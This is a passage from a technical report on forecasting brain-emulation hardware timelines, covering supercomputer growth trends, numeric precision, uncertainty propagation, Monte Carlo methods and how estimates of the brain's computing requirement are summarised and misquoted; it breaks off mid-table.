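Growth at the top of the list has been slower than either the chart or the roadmap's optimistic line implied. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* gives the leader's LINPACK speed in November 2026 as 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s. That machine is LineShine, in Shenzhen, which ran the whole-brain simulation. Roadrunner reached 1.026 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 2008, so the leader's speed has grown by 3.33 orders of magnitude in a little over 18 years, or tenfold about every 5.5 years. If it had doubled every 1.1 years, the leader would now run at about 10^20 FLOP/s, some fifty times faster than LineShine.

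The slowdown is greater lower down the list. The roadmap's formula for the 500th-ranked machine gives a decade time of 3.92 years and a 2008 speed of about 9 × 10^12 FLOP/s. (The printed figure is 9 × 10^6, which only makes sense in millions of FLOP/s.) The 500th-ranked machine now runs at 2.857 × 10^15 FLOP/s, so the decade time at that rank has been about 7.4 years since 2008.

Growth was slower still in the latest half-year, when the combined speed of all 500 machines rose by 4.4%. At that rate, a tenfold increase would take nearly 27 years. Only 27 machines were new, the fewest since the list began in 1993. But six months is too short a period to extrapolate from, and the result depends heavily on which part of the list is measured. The top ten didn't change, while the machine in 50th place was 12% faster than the one that held that place in June.

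According to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500*, the Top500's organisers blame the list's slowdown on demand from AI companies, which has made memory and other components hard to get. They don't think the technology itself is slowing. They also cite an estimate that five large American cloud companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they are right, the list has become a poor measure of how much computing power exists, though it may still be a fair measure of what a national laboratory can obtain.

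AI data centres follow a much steeper trend. The research group Epoch AI, whose figures ITPro reports, found that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year, or tenfold every 2.5 years. The two largest sites together have the equivalent of about 2.1 million H100s. An H100 is an NVIDIA chip that performs roughly 10^15 16-bit operations per second, so the sites' combined peak is about 2 × 10^21 operations per second. On paper, anyone with tens of billions of dollars can already exceed 10^21, the corrected figure for level 5.

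Sales totals, however, mostly track spending. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that performance per dollar at a given precision improves by about 30% a year, a decade time of 8.8 years. If both rates held at once, spending on AI chips would have to grow about 1.9-fold a year. A forecast for a fixed budget should use the slower trend. Forecasters who use the 2.5-year decade time are also assuming that the budget nearly doubles every year, and they should state that assumption.

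Energy efficiency has slowed as well. Koomey's law is the observation that computations per unit of energy doubled about every 1.6 years from the 1940s onward. Since about 2000 the doubling time has been closer to 2.6 years, which lengthens the time for a tenfold gain from about five years to nearly nine. A trendline through the fastest supercomputers can hide this slowdown. By the figures in IT-Online's *Chinese debutant is world’s most powerful supercomputer* (2026), LineShine is 22% faster than El Capitan, the previous record-holder, but performs 15% fewer operations per second for each watt.

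### Which FLOP/s

LINPACK results for the TOP500 are measured in 64-bit arithmetic. A standard 64-bit number carries about 16 significant decimal digits, and a 16-bit one carries about three. Bridge design and weather forecasting often need the extra digits because rounding errors build up over billions of steps. Neural networks usually work well enough without them. Shorter numbers use less memory and need smaller circuits, so a chip of the same size can process more of them per second.

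How much faster a supercomputer runs at lower precision depends on the machine. Lux, a new American supercomputer, is rated at 3.17 × 10^17 FLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic, 2 × 10^19 in 8-bit and 4 × 10^19 in 4-bit, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*. For an emulation that needs 10^18 operations per second, Lux has twenty times the necessary speed if 8 bits are enough, but only about a third of it if 64 are needed. LineShine has no special hardware for low-precision arithmetic, and its speed rises only 3.6-fold on a benchmark that mixes precisions.

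Updating an old chart with figures measured at a different precision can exaggerate progress. Suppose the points up to 2020 are 64-bit LINPACK results and the later ones are 8-bit ratings for AI machines. On a machine like Lux, the switch alone raises the figure by a factor of 63, or 1.8 orders of magnitude. If the trend is a tenfold increase every 5.5 years, that adds about ten years of spurious progress.

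Even at the same precision, benchmark results can differ by more than that. LineShine's 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s on LINPACK is about 80% of its theoretical peak. On HPCG, a benchmark for calculations that fetch scattered data from memory, it reaches 2.2 × 10^16, or 1% of its LINPACK speed, which is still the highest in the world, according to IT-Online. The brain simulation on the same machine also ran at about 1% of peak, so for a model of that type, HPCG is probably a better guide to supply than LINPACK. Switching to HPCG would lower the trendline's starting point by two orders of magnitude. At a decade time of 5.5 years, this would make the crossing date 11 years later, unless the requirement already allowed for the processors' idle time.

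### Straight lines and curves

All of these dates depend on supply continuing to grow at a constant percentage rate. A small change in that rate can shift the dates more than the choice between two series does.

A straight trendline that starts at LineShine's speed in late 2026 and rises tenfold every 5.5 years reaches a requirement of 10^22 FLOP/s in 2047. If the slope doubles after ten years, the crossing comes around 2042, and if it halves, around 2057. The slowdown delays the crossing by ten years because it doubles the roughly ten years that remained, while the speed-up halves them and so brings the crossing forward by only five.

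A gradual slowdown can remove the date altogether. Suppose the slope halves every ten years. The growth still to come then has a finite total:

10 / (5.5 × ln 2) ≈ 2.6 orders of magnitude

Supply levels off just below 10^21 FLOP/s and never reaches 10^22. For the first few years, this curve would be hard to tell from a straight line, especially when the only data points are a few record-holding machines that arrive at irregular intervals.

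A forecaster can compare a straight line, two lines joined at a break, and a curve with an extra term in t², which bends upward or downward depending on its sign, by fitting each to all but the last few years of data and checking which best predicts those years. A better fit to the past proves little by itself, because the more flexible shapes will always fit at least as well. Growth in instructions per dollar slowed in the 1970s and 1980s and then sped up, so a forecaster who had fitted a downward-bending curve in 1988 would have been badly wrong by 2008.

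Sandberg and Bostrom considered how the trend might end. They cite a 2004 study's prediction that heat would become the main obstacle for massively parallel machines, with performance between 10^18 and 10^21 FLOP/s after 2016. They didn't think the limits of one technology would stop growth, since computing had already moved from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. They thought growth was more likely to end for economic reasons, such as falling demand or factories becoming too expensive. The current slowdown in the TOP500 is also economic, but it comes from too much demand for chips. Because it could reverse if the AI boom fades, it's weak evidence of a permanent bend in the trend. The slower gains per watt and per dollar are better evidence.

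### A similar dispute over pretraining loss

AI companies are having much the same argument about a different trendline. Large language models first learn, in pretraining, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly they predict text held back from training, so lower is better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. It also proposed limits, based on this and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could monitor AI well enough.

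The slope is in dispute because it changed. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two joined lines to OpenAI's data for the evaluation group METR. Loss falls by 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, and the model behind OpenAI's mathematical breakthroughs was at about 0.76. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the recent slope and 2.7 years at the old one.

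Which slope to extend depends on why it changed. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and computing, and only in smaller part to AI doing the research. The forum user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep segment is a one-off catch-up, and the average over the whole period may be the better guide. The figure fell from 0.99 for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to 0.76 in 2026, an average of roughly 0.06 a year. At that rate, it would reach 0.70 in about a year. The steep segment covers less than a year, so the data can't yet rule out a one-off catch-up.

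Some of the bend might not be real. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi passes on a concern that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. The post also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. thezvi doubts it, but notes that the amount of held-back text is small.

The scale is also a problem because some text is unpredictable, so loss can't fall to zero, and OpenAI doesn't know where the floor is. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would remove a quarter of the avoidable loss if the floor were 0.3, but nearly half if it were 0.6. A straight-line trend in raw loss must eventually flatten as it nears the floor, even if the models keep improving just as fast in every way that matters.

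The measure is also disputed. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the equivalent curve for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks and are rewarded for success. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the post, GPT-4o and o3 have almost identical losses, 0.904 and 0.902, but score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, and scores 137. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

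Switching to capability scores wouldn't settle the shape of the curve. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared four measures and found signs of acceleration in three. A single straight line best fitted the fourth, which uses a set of coding tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on working under such constraints. As with 64-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, the slope partly reflects what developers have been trying to improve.

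## From ranges of computing power to ranges of dates

A forecaster with ranges for R and D still has to turn them into dates. The crossing-date formula, t = t0 + D · log10(R/S0), converts a ratio of computing power into years, so it also converts uncertainty about the ratio into uncertainty about the date.

### One order of magnitude, or seven

If two estimates of R differ by w orders of magnitude, their crossing dates differ by D·w years. The starting supply cancels out, so a bigger budget moves the whole range of dates earlier without narrowing it. The table shows the results for the roadmap's two decade times.

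| Spread in R | Example | Years apart at D = 3.7 | Years apart at D = 6.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 order | One input wrong by a factor of ten | 3.7 | 6.4 |
| 7 orders | Levels 4 to 6 (10^18 to 10^25) | 26 | 45 |
| 15 orders | Levels 3 to 9 (10^15 to 10^30) | 56 | 96 |
| 31 orders | All published values (10^12 to 10^43) | 115 | 198 |

Sandberg and Bostrom use the same arithmetic to date animal emulations. A mouse brain has about three orders of magnitude fewer synapses than a human one, so they expect mouse emulations 11 or 19 years before human ones, depending on the trendline.

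They also remark that exact numbers aren't necessary, because another order of magnitude adds only about five years. In context, the remark is about the inputs to each row of their tables, such as the number of connections or the bytes needed to store one. It's reasonable for those inputs, because a tenfold error in the synapse count moves the date by less than the gap between the two trendlines.

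But the remark doesn't apply to the choice between rows. Levels 4 and 6 are seven orders of magnitude apart, which puts their dates 26 years apart, and a policymaker would plan very differently for those two dates. At fifteen orders and the slower decade time, the gap is 96 years, longer than electronic computers have existed.

### Errors in the slope

An error in D matters more the further away the requirement is. In 2008, $1 million bought about 10^13 FLOP/s, nine orders of magnitude below the roadmap's published figure for level 5, 10^22. Supply would take about 32 years to reach that figure with a decade time of 3.5 years, and about 78 years with a decade time of 8.7. For a requirement only one order of magnitude away, the same two decade times give dates about five years apart.

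To combine the two kinds of error, write x for the distance log10(R/S0), so that t = t0 + D·x. If the estimate of x is wrong by a small amount δx and the estimate of D by δD, the date is wrong by approximately

D·δx + x·δD

Squaring this and averaging over many possible errors gives the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. If the errors in R and D are independent, the cross term averages to zero. If S0 is also known, the only uncertainty in x comes from R, and the result is

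Var(t) ≈ D² · Var(log R) + x² · Var(D)

This is a case of what metrologists call the law of propagation of uncertainty. NIST's *Combining uncertainty components* explains that the law is a first-order approximation, so it works best when the errors are small.

The two terms are equal when the standard deviation of log R divided by x equals the standard deviation of D divided by D. Suppose that 10^18 to 10^25 is a 95% range for R and 3.5 to 8.7 years is a 95% range for D. The standard deviations are then about 1.8 orders of magnitude for log R and 1.3 years for D. With D at 5.6 years, uncertainty in the requirement contributes a standard deviation of 10 years at any distance. Uncertainty in the slope contributes 4 years if the requirement is three orders of magnitude away and 12 years if it is nine. The two contributions are equal at about eight orders of magnitude.

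In 2008, better data on the trend would have improved a level 5 forecast about as much as better neuroscience. As computers improve and supply gets closer to the requirement, the slope term shrinks towards zero, but the requirement term stays at ten years, and only research on the brain can reduce it.

The formula gives equal margins for early and late errors, but a symmetric error in the slope produces an asymmetric error in the date. Growth of nine orders of magnitude takes 45 years at 0.2 orders a year, 30 years at 0.3 and 90 years at 0.1, so a forecast based on 0.2 can be 15 years too late or 45 years too early. The formula also assumes that the errors in R and D are independent, but a forecaster who decides that memory is the real limit has to change both.

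### Two kinds of band around a trendline

Software that fits a trendline usually draws a band around it, but there are two kinds, and they can differ greatly in width. A confidence band covers uncertainty about where the line should go, while a prediction band covers uncertainty about where a new data point will fall. New points scatter around even a perfectly placed line.

For a line fitted to n computers, Penn State's *Lesson 8*, a statistics course page, derives both. In this report's notation, the confidence band in year t is

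ŷ ± q · s · √(1/n + (t − t̄)² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

and the prediction band is

ŷ ± q · s · √(1 + 1/n + (t − t̄)² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

Here ŷ is the height of the line, s measures the scatter of the points around it, and q is a multiplier of about 2 for 95% coverage. The two bands differ only in the extra 1 under the square root, which accounts for the scatter of the new point. Both bands widen as t moves away from the average year of the data, and a forecast year is always outside the data.

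Penn State's example is the Old Faithful geyser, where longer eruptions are followed by longer waits. With data on 107 eruptions, the average wait after an eruption of 4.8 minutes is 85.4 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 83.3 to 87.5. The prediction interval for the next wait runs from 72.0 to 98.8 minutes, more than six times as wide. Data on thousands more eruptions would shrink the confidence interval almost to zero, but the prediction interval would stay wide because individual waits vary.

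At the level R, the confidence band for computing power gives a range of dates for the typical machine to reach R, and the prediction band gives a range for a particular machine. If a band extends h orders of magnitude above and below the trend line, its range of dates extends roughly D·h years either side of the date when the line crosses R. The roadmap's narrow range for D, 5.3 to 5.9 years, is a confidence interval for the slope, so it leaves out the scatter of individual machines.

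Both formulas assume that a straight line is the right shape. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from METR, shows how much can depend on that assumption. It measures an AI model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for the tasks that the model completes half of the time. Across 11 models released between 2019 and 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. Extending that trend to tasks that take a person a month gave an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030. Extending the steeper trend from 2024 and 2025 alone gave early 2027, outside that interval.

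The units of that forecast are a further problem, because a month of work is 167 hours and the longest tasks with measured human times take about 30. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) points out that the roughly straight relationship is not guaranteed to hold for longer tasks, so the curve could become unusually flat or steep. No band calculated from the existing tasks can include that risk.

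### Testing bands on past technologies

The formulas for both bands also assume that each point's deviation from the line is independent of the one before, which isn't true of technology prices. If a shortage makes chips expensive this year, next year's price will probably start from that higher level instead of returning to the old trendline.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, therefore model progress as a random walk with drift. If y is the logarithm of a technology's cost, then

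y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

where μ is the average yearly change and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. Every shock permanently shifts the starting point for later years. To forecast τ years ahead, they take the latest cost and add τ times the average change over the past m years. That average depends only on the first and last costs in the period, because everything in between cancels.

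The forecast can go wrong in two ways. The τ future shocks add up to an error with variance K²τ. The estimated drift is also slightly wrong. Its variance is K²/m, and since the forecast multiplies the drift by τ, it contributes K²τ²/m. The total is

K² · (τ + τ²/m)

Future shocks account for most of the forecast variance when the forecast covers fewer years than the data, and error in the estimated drift accounts for most of it when the forecast covers more. With five years of past changes and a 20-year forecast, future shocks contribute 20% of the variance and error in the drift contributes 80%.

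Farmer and Lafond tested this on cost records for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and many industrial chemicals. They forecast costs up to 20 years ahead from each possible past date, using only the previous five yearly changes. This produced 6,391 forecasts that they could compare with the actual costs.

The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice what the simple model implied, probably because shocks tend to persist, so that one bad year makes another more likely. When Farmer and Lafond added this to the model, with a correlation parameter of 0.63, the predicted errors matched the real ones at nearly all horizons. But they chose 0.63 because it gave that match, and averages of the estimates for individual technologies were only about 0.25. There was also some sign that progress was slower than forecast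 at horizons beyond 11 years.

The test might make the method look slightly more accurate than it is, because Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of the original 66 technologies that showed no statistically significant improvement over their whole record. A forecaster in the middle of that record wouldn't have known which ones to drop. Still, few technological forecasting methods have been tested on this scale, and the adjusted formula gives a realistic minimum width for a band.

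For transistors, they report that cost fell tenfold every 4.6 years on average, with a yearly K of 0.24 in natural logarithms. With the 37 yearly changes in that record and a correlation of 0.63, the formula predicts a fall of 4.3 orders of magnitude over the next 20 years, with a 95% range from about 2.8 to 5.9. Even for a trend this steady, the range spans about three orders of magnitude, which is less than half of the seven that separate levels 4 and 6.

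Farmer and Lafond also calculate the probability that one technology will be cheaper than another by a given year. Their formula works equally well for supply and a disputed requirement. If both logarithms are roughly normally distributed, the probability that supply exceeds R in year t is

Φ( (log S − log R) / √(σ_S² + σ_R²) )

where log S and log R are the central estimates, the two σ's are their standard deviations, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution (Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84%).

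In the simple example from the start of the report, supply is 10^15 FLOP/s in 2025, the decade time is five years and the requirement is 10^18 FLOP/s. We also assume here that supply is as volatile as the cost of transistors. If the requirement is known exactly, the probability that supply has crossed it is 2% in 2035 and 98% in 2050. If the requirement has a standard deviation of 1.8 orders of magnitude, the probability is 30% in 2035 and 84% in 2050, and there is a 5% chance that supply had already crossed it in 2025. The median date is 2040 in both cases.

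One objection to extrapolating over time is that production experience, rather than time, makes technology cheaper. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested this on 51 products and technologies and found that it forecast about as well as a plain time trend. This is because cumulative production usually grows exponentially, which makes the two rules' predictions nearly the same. The predictions would diverge if production growth sped up or slowed down. If Wright's law is right, a long boom in AI chips should make costs fall faster, and the end of the boom should slow the decline.

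### Why multiplying best guesses hides the tails

Forecasters can test the supply side against decades of prices. They have no comparable data for R, and most estimates of it come from multiplying several uncertain numbers. The same problem affects estimates of the number of alien civilisations, which use the Drake equation to multiply seven factors, such as the rate of star formation and the fraction of habitable planets on which life begins. Best guesses for each factor often imply that the galaxy should contain many civilisations, yet astronomers haven't found any, a puzzle known as the Fermi paradox.

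Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the paradox comes from using best guesses. In their invented example, nine conditions must hold for a civilisation to arise at a star. The probability of each could be anything from 0 to 0.2, so the best guess is 0.1. Multiplying the nine best guesses gives one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilisations, and the chance of it having none would be 3.7 × 10^−44.

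They then repeat the calculation by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each factor from its range and multiplies the values together, many times over. The galaxy is empty in 21.45% of these runs. The average number of civilisations is still 100, but the median is only about 9, because a few very crowded galaxies pull up the average. One or two factors near zero are enough to make the product tiny, and with nine factors that happens fairly often. The best guesses gave the right average but far too low a probability of an empty galaxy.

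When forecasters neglect one extreme of R, it is usually a very high requirement, which implies a very late date. A forecaster who multiplies together the most likely numbers of parts, operations and updates gets a single date, with no indication of how probable it is that the true date is 50 years later.

Multiplying all the low values together and all the high values together, as Carlsmith's main calculation does, makes the opposite error if the factors are independent. His ranges for synapses, spike rates and operations per spike span one, one and two orders of magnitude, so their product spans four. But three independent factors are unlikely to all be at the top of their ranges at once. On a logarithmic scale, the width of a combined range with the same coverage is the square root of the sum of the squared widths, √(1² + 1² + 2²), or about 2.4 orders of magnitude.

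The number of parts and the number of updates rise together across emulation levels, so the factors are not independent. From level 4 to level 10, parts increase by 10 orders of magnitude, updates by 12 and operations by 2. The total is 24 orders, or 89 years at D = 3.7. A simulation that drew the three factors independently would give a range of about 16 orders, which would shorten the range of dates by roughly 30 years.

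### Medians, means and dates

For their actual estimate, Sandberg and colleagues gave each factor in the Drake equation a distribution based on current science. The resulting distribution for the number of civilisations in the galaxy had a mean of 27 million and a median of 0.32. Both figures summarise it correctly, though they differ by almost eight orders of magnitude.

A gap like this appears whenever a quantity is uncertain on a logarithmic scale. If one expert says R is 10^15 and another says 10^25, the ordinary average is 5 × 10^24, which is practically the higher estimate. The midpoint of the logarithms is 10^20. For a normal distribution of log R with standard deviation σ, the mean of R is above the median by

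(σ² · ln 10) / 2 orders of magnitude

If we again treat 10^18 to 10^25 as a 95% range, the median is 10^21.5 and σ is about 1.8. By the formula, the mean is about 10^25.2, which is 3.7 orders of magnitude above the median and above the top of the range. A forecaster who used the mean would get a date 14 years later than the median date on the supercomputer trendline and 24 years later on the commodity trendline.

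The median is safer because, for a given trendline, the median of R converts to the median crossing date. Half of the probability for R lies below its median, and lower requirements always mean earlier dates. Quartiles and other percentiles convert the same way. Farmer and Lafond forecast median costs for a similar reason, since the mean cost depends on the variance and grows without limit at very long horizons. The mean date is infinite if there is any chance that supply levels off and never reaches R.

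### Sandberg's simulation of brain emulation

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, applied the random-draw method to the whole forecast, including scanning and neuroscience. The program generated 100,000 scenarios, each in the same way:

1. It picks a level of detail at random, centred on detailed electrophysiology (about level 5) with a spread of about one level, and takes the requirement from the roadmap.
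2. It picks a budget between $1 million and $1 billion. All orders of magnitude are equally likely, so a budget under $10 million is as probable as one over $100 million.
3. It draws a random sample of past computers, fits an S-shaped curve that eventually levels off, and finds the year in which the budget buys enough computing power.
4. It picks a date within the next 30 years for the start of large-scale scanning research. Success follows after about ten years, with a standard deviation of ten.
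5. It picks a date for the neuroscience needed to turn a scan into a working model, counted from the same start but with a standard deviation of 30 years.
6. Emulation arrives when the last of the three (hardware, scanning and neuroscience) is ready.

The last step gives a later date than a hardware forecast alone. If three independent conditions each had a 50% chance of being met by 2060, the chance of all three would be one in eight.

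The median arrival date was 2064, with a quarter of arrivals before 2053, a quarter after 2080, and only 2.4% before 2040. Hardware was the last to arrive in 56% of cases, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. Sandberg points out that which one arrives last affects how much warning people would get. If it is hardware, emulations of smaller animals will work years before human ones, whereas if it is neuroscience, success could come suddenly in a field that seemed stuck.

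These dates cover only the scenarios in which emulation arrives. In 20% of scenarios, the hardware curve levelled off too low for emulation, so it never arrived. When those scenarios are included, the probability of emulation by 2064 falls from 50% to 40%, and the probability by 2080 is 60%.

Sandberg also ran the model with other hardware assumptions:

| Hardware assumption | Never enough computing power | First quartile | Median | Third quartile |
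|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-shaped curve, data from Koh and Magee | 20% | 2053 | 2064 | 2080 |
| S-shaped curve, data from Nordhaus | 51% | 2047 | 2059 | 2074 |
| Plain exponential | 0% | 2101 | 2115 | 2129 |

Switching to Nordhaus's data raises the share of scenarios that never reach emulation from 20% to 51%. The median date among the remaining scenarios moves five years earlier because those with slow hardware, which would have produced late dates, drop out of the calculation. Only about a quarter of all scenarios reach emulation by 2059, and the full set has no median date because fewer than half ever reach it. A report that leaves the failures out of its median should always give the failure rate as well.

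The plain exponential has the opposite effect. Although it eventually reaches any requirement, its median is 51 years later than the main result, because a single exponential follows the slower long-run trend while the S-shaped curves pick up the acceleration after 2000. The middle halves of the two distributions don't overlap. So the choice of curve, which Sandberg made before drawing any random numbers, matters more than all the randomness inside the main version of the model. Sandberg says the alternatives do not change the conclusions drastically, but a reader who wants a date will find that hard to accept.

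Some of the hardware scenarios are also physically implausible. For 2100, the model's 90% range runs from 1.3 × 10^9 to 3.0 × 10^46 million instructions per second per dollar, a spread of 37 orders of magnitude. Sandberg cites a physical limit of about 10^50 bits per second per kilogram of matter. At the top of the range, one dollar would have to buy at least 300 kilograms of computer running at that limit.

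Sandberg acknowledges that the model mostly combines his own guesses, but anyone can see those guesses and replace them. The main purpose of an earlier web tool, The Uncertain Future, was to let people enter their own guesses. Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009), in *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*, describe how visitors entered probability distributions for questions such as how long Moore's law would last, how much computation a brain model needs and how likely a nuclear war is. The tool then combined them into a distribution for the arrival of human-level AI. For the brain's requirement, visitors could load a ready-made distribution, such as one based on Bostrom, centred on 10^19.3 with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, or one based on Kurzweil, centred on 10^14.5 with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude.

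Many users found that their answers gave less than half of the total probability to the future they thought of as the main one, because several modest uncertainties had multiplied into a large one. The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions* warned that people tend to be overconfident and advised users to widen their distributions. It also suggested comparing the combined result with a direct guess at the date, since a large difference means that at least one of the two is wrong.

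### When part of the range is already past

When supply passes the lowest estimates of R, the range of dates begins in the past. On a trendline that starts at LineShine's speed and has a decade time of 5.5 years, requirements from 10^18 to 10^25 give dates from two years ago to 37 years from now. The roadmap had a milder version of this problem in 2008. Its memory table lists "Present" for the two lowest levels, so readers can't tell whether supply passed them one month or ten years earlier.

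AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) forecasts when a computer will match the brain's computing power for the price of a human worker. It assumes a worker costs about $100 an hour, which over three years would pay for a $2.6 million machine. Matching the brain would then require between 4 × 10^9 and 1.3 × 10^11 FLOP/s per dollar, while cheap hardware in 2017 offered between 3 × 10^8 and 3 × 10^10. With performance per dollar growing by 16% to 78% a year, the extreme values put the date between 14 years in the past and 41 years in the future.

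Both ends of that range use the slowest growth rate, 16%. At 78%, the range would run only from 3.5 years back to 10.5 years ahead. Slower growth makes a future crossing later. It also makes a past crossing earlier, because supply must have taken longer to climb from the requirement to its present level. Uncertainty about the growth rate therefore widens the range in both directions.

When AI Impacts used full distributions instead of extreme values, the range narrowed to between 14 years ago and 22 years ahead, because the inputs are unlikely to all be extreme at once. A much wider set of estimates for the brain gave a range from 31 years ago to 99 years ahead. AI Impacts summarised these results as a 30% chance that the crossing had already happened, a 45% chance that it would happen between then and 2040, and a 25% chance that it would come later. These probabilities are easier to use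 than a range that includes a negative number, and they keep the past and the future separate.

The forecast should keep the 30% for past dates only if the event could have happened without anyone noticing. Nobody can observe a computer reaching an unknown requirement, so the crossing may well have happened already, and the 30% should stay. A working human emulation would be hard to miss. If the same percentages had described that event, the forecaster would have to remove the 30% and divide the rest by 0.7, which gives 64% by 2040 and 36% later.

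A past crossing date can also be evidence about R, though it is often weak. Grace (2015) calculated that, on Moravec's estimate of the brain, hardware became cheaper than a $100-an-hour human in about 2009. If the estimate was right and hardware mattered much more than software, the robot revolution should already have begun. It hadn't, so at least one of the two assumptions was wrong, but we can't tell which from the calculation.

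Sandberg and colleagues show how much the strength of such evidence can vary. They start with a 52% probability that humanity is alone in the galaxy. Finding no signals from 1,000 nearby stars raises it only to 53%, because we would probably find none even in a galaxy with many civilisations. Finding no sign that others have settled the galaxy raises it to as much as 99.6%, because in their model settlers would have had plenty of time to arrive. The absence of a human brain emulation is weak evidence about R, more like the lack of signals from 1,000 stars. Nobody has scanned a whole human brain finely enough to emulate it, so there would be no emulation today whether R was 10^15 or 10^25.

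## One number, one range or separate cases

A forecaster with several conflicting estimates of R can report one number, one range, or a separate result for each estimate. Later authors tend to shorten what they cite, so the choice depends partly on how much information each form would lose when shortened.

### Ranges in citation

The roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom can yield at least four ranges for R:

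| Range (FLOP/s) | Orders of magnitude | Figures it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 to 10^25 | 7 | Levels 4 to 6, which most workshop participants favoured |
| 10^15 to 10^30 | 15 | Levels 3 to 9 |
| 10^12 to 10^28 | 16 | Older estimates collected in an appendix |
| 10^15 to 10^43 | 28 | Levels 3 to 10 |

With a decade time of 5.5 years, the narrowest of these spreads the crossing date over 39 years and the widest over 154.

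Zanichelli and colleagues present the 15-order range as the roadmap's own, without mentioning that the table continues to level 10. They consider atom-by-atom emulation unrealistic, which would be a fair reason to stop at level 9, but readers who see only the range can't tell that they left out a case. The 16-order range in AI Impacts (2015) describes what various authors have estimated, so it isn't the same kind of range as one taken from the table of levels.

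The top of Zanichelli and colleagues' storage range is the probable misprint described earlier. The two ends of the range match the first and last rows of the roadmap's appendix table, but the rows in between range from about 10^9 bits to 10^8432 bits. Sandberg and Bostrom note that 10^8432 bits is far beyond the physical limit on how much information matter can hold.

At least one summary of the roadmap gives 2029 as the year when there will be enough computing power for level 6, but that is the date for memory. The optimistic date for processing is 2044.

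Carlsmith's results are easy to misreport because he gives three figures for the computing power that the brain's tasks require. He considers 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s a plausible range, thinks 10^15 is probably enough, and puts the chance that the tasks need more than 10^21 at under 10%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), for example, report in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* that his four methods "converge on a broad range" from 10^15 to 10^21.

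That range starts near his best guess and ends at a level he thinks is probably higher than the requirement. Its midpoint is 10^18, a thousand times his best guess, which delays the forecast date by 16 or 17 years if computing grows tenfold every 5.5 years. The methods don't really converge either, since one of them gives only an upper bound.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think his figures are much too low. They argue that a synapse is far too complicated to represent with a single number, and that neurons also compute while they aren't firing, so counting spikes misses most of the computation. Their own estimate for the brain is 10^20 to 10^21. They use it to forecast whether AI will be able to do nearly all valuable human work at human cost or less by 2043. They are 80% sure that such an AI would need an amount of computing within four orders of magnitude of the brain's, in either direction.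 Combining this with a hardware forecast gives them a 16% chance that the AI would cost less than $25 an hour to run. They multiply that by nine other probabilities to get their final forecast of 0.4%.

By then a range of eight orders of magnitude has become a single percentage, and a reader can't see how much of the answer depends on R, though a rough reconstruction is possible. They think today's hardware is five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than the brain and will gain at most two, so R would have to be three orders below their estimate. If log R is normally distributed with the spread they give, the chance of that is about 17%, close to their figure. If the distribution is centred on Carlsmith's 10^15 instead, the chance is about 79%, and the final answer rises from 0.4% to 2%. Their headline of "less than 1%" therefore depends on which estimate of R is right.

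Two papers from 2026 use narrower figures. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* takes only 10^15 from Carlsmith, without his range or his 10%. Sharma uses 10^16 with one order of magnitude either way, and credits the range partly to the roadmap. The levels favoured at the roadmap's workshop start at 10^18, above the top of Sharma's range, though the range fits some of the older estimates in the appendix, such as Kurzweil's 2 × 10^16. Sharma also first describes one order of magnitude as the minimum uncertainty, but later treats it as the maximum by asking readers to take the results as good to within a factor of ten.

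### Merging single numbers

An author who wants one number from several can take the arithmetic mean, the median, or the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the estimates. (With an even number of estimates, the median here is the midpoint of the middle two on a logarithmic scale.)

Suppose three experts give the roadmap's figures for levels 4, 5 and 6, and a fourth then gives the roadmap's figure for level 10. The dates assume that supply starts at LineShine's speed in late 2026 and grows tenfold every 5.5 years.

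| Method | 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 | Date | With 10^43 added | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
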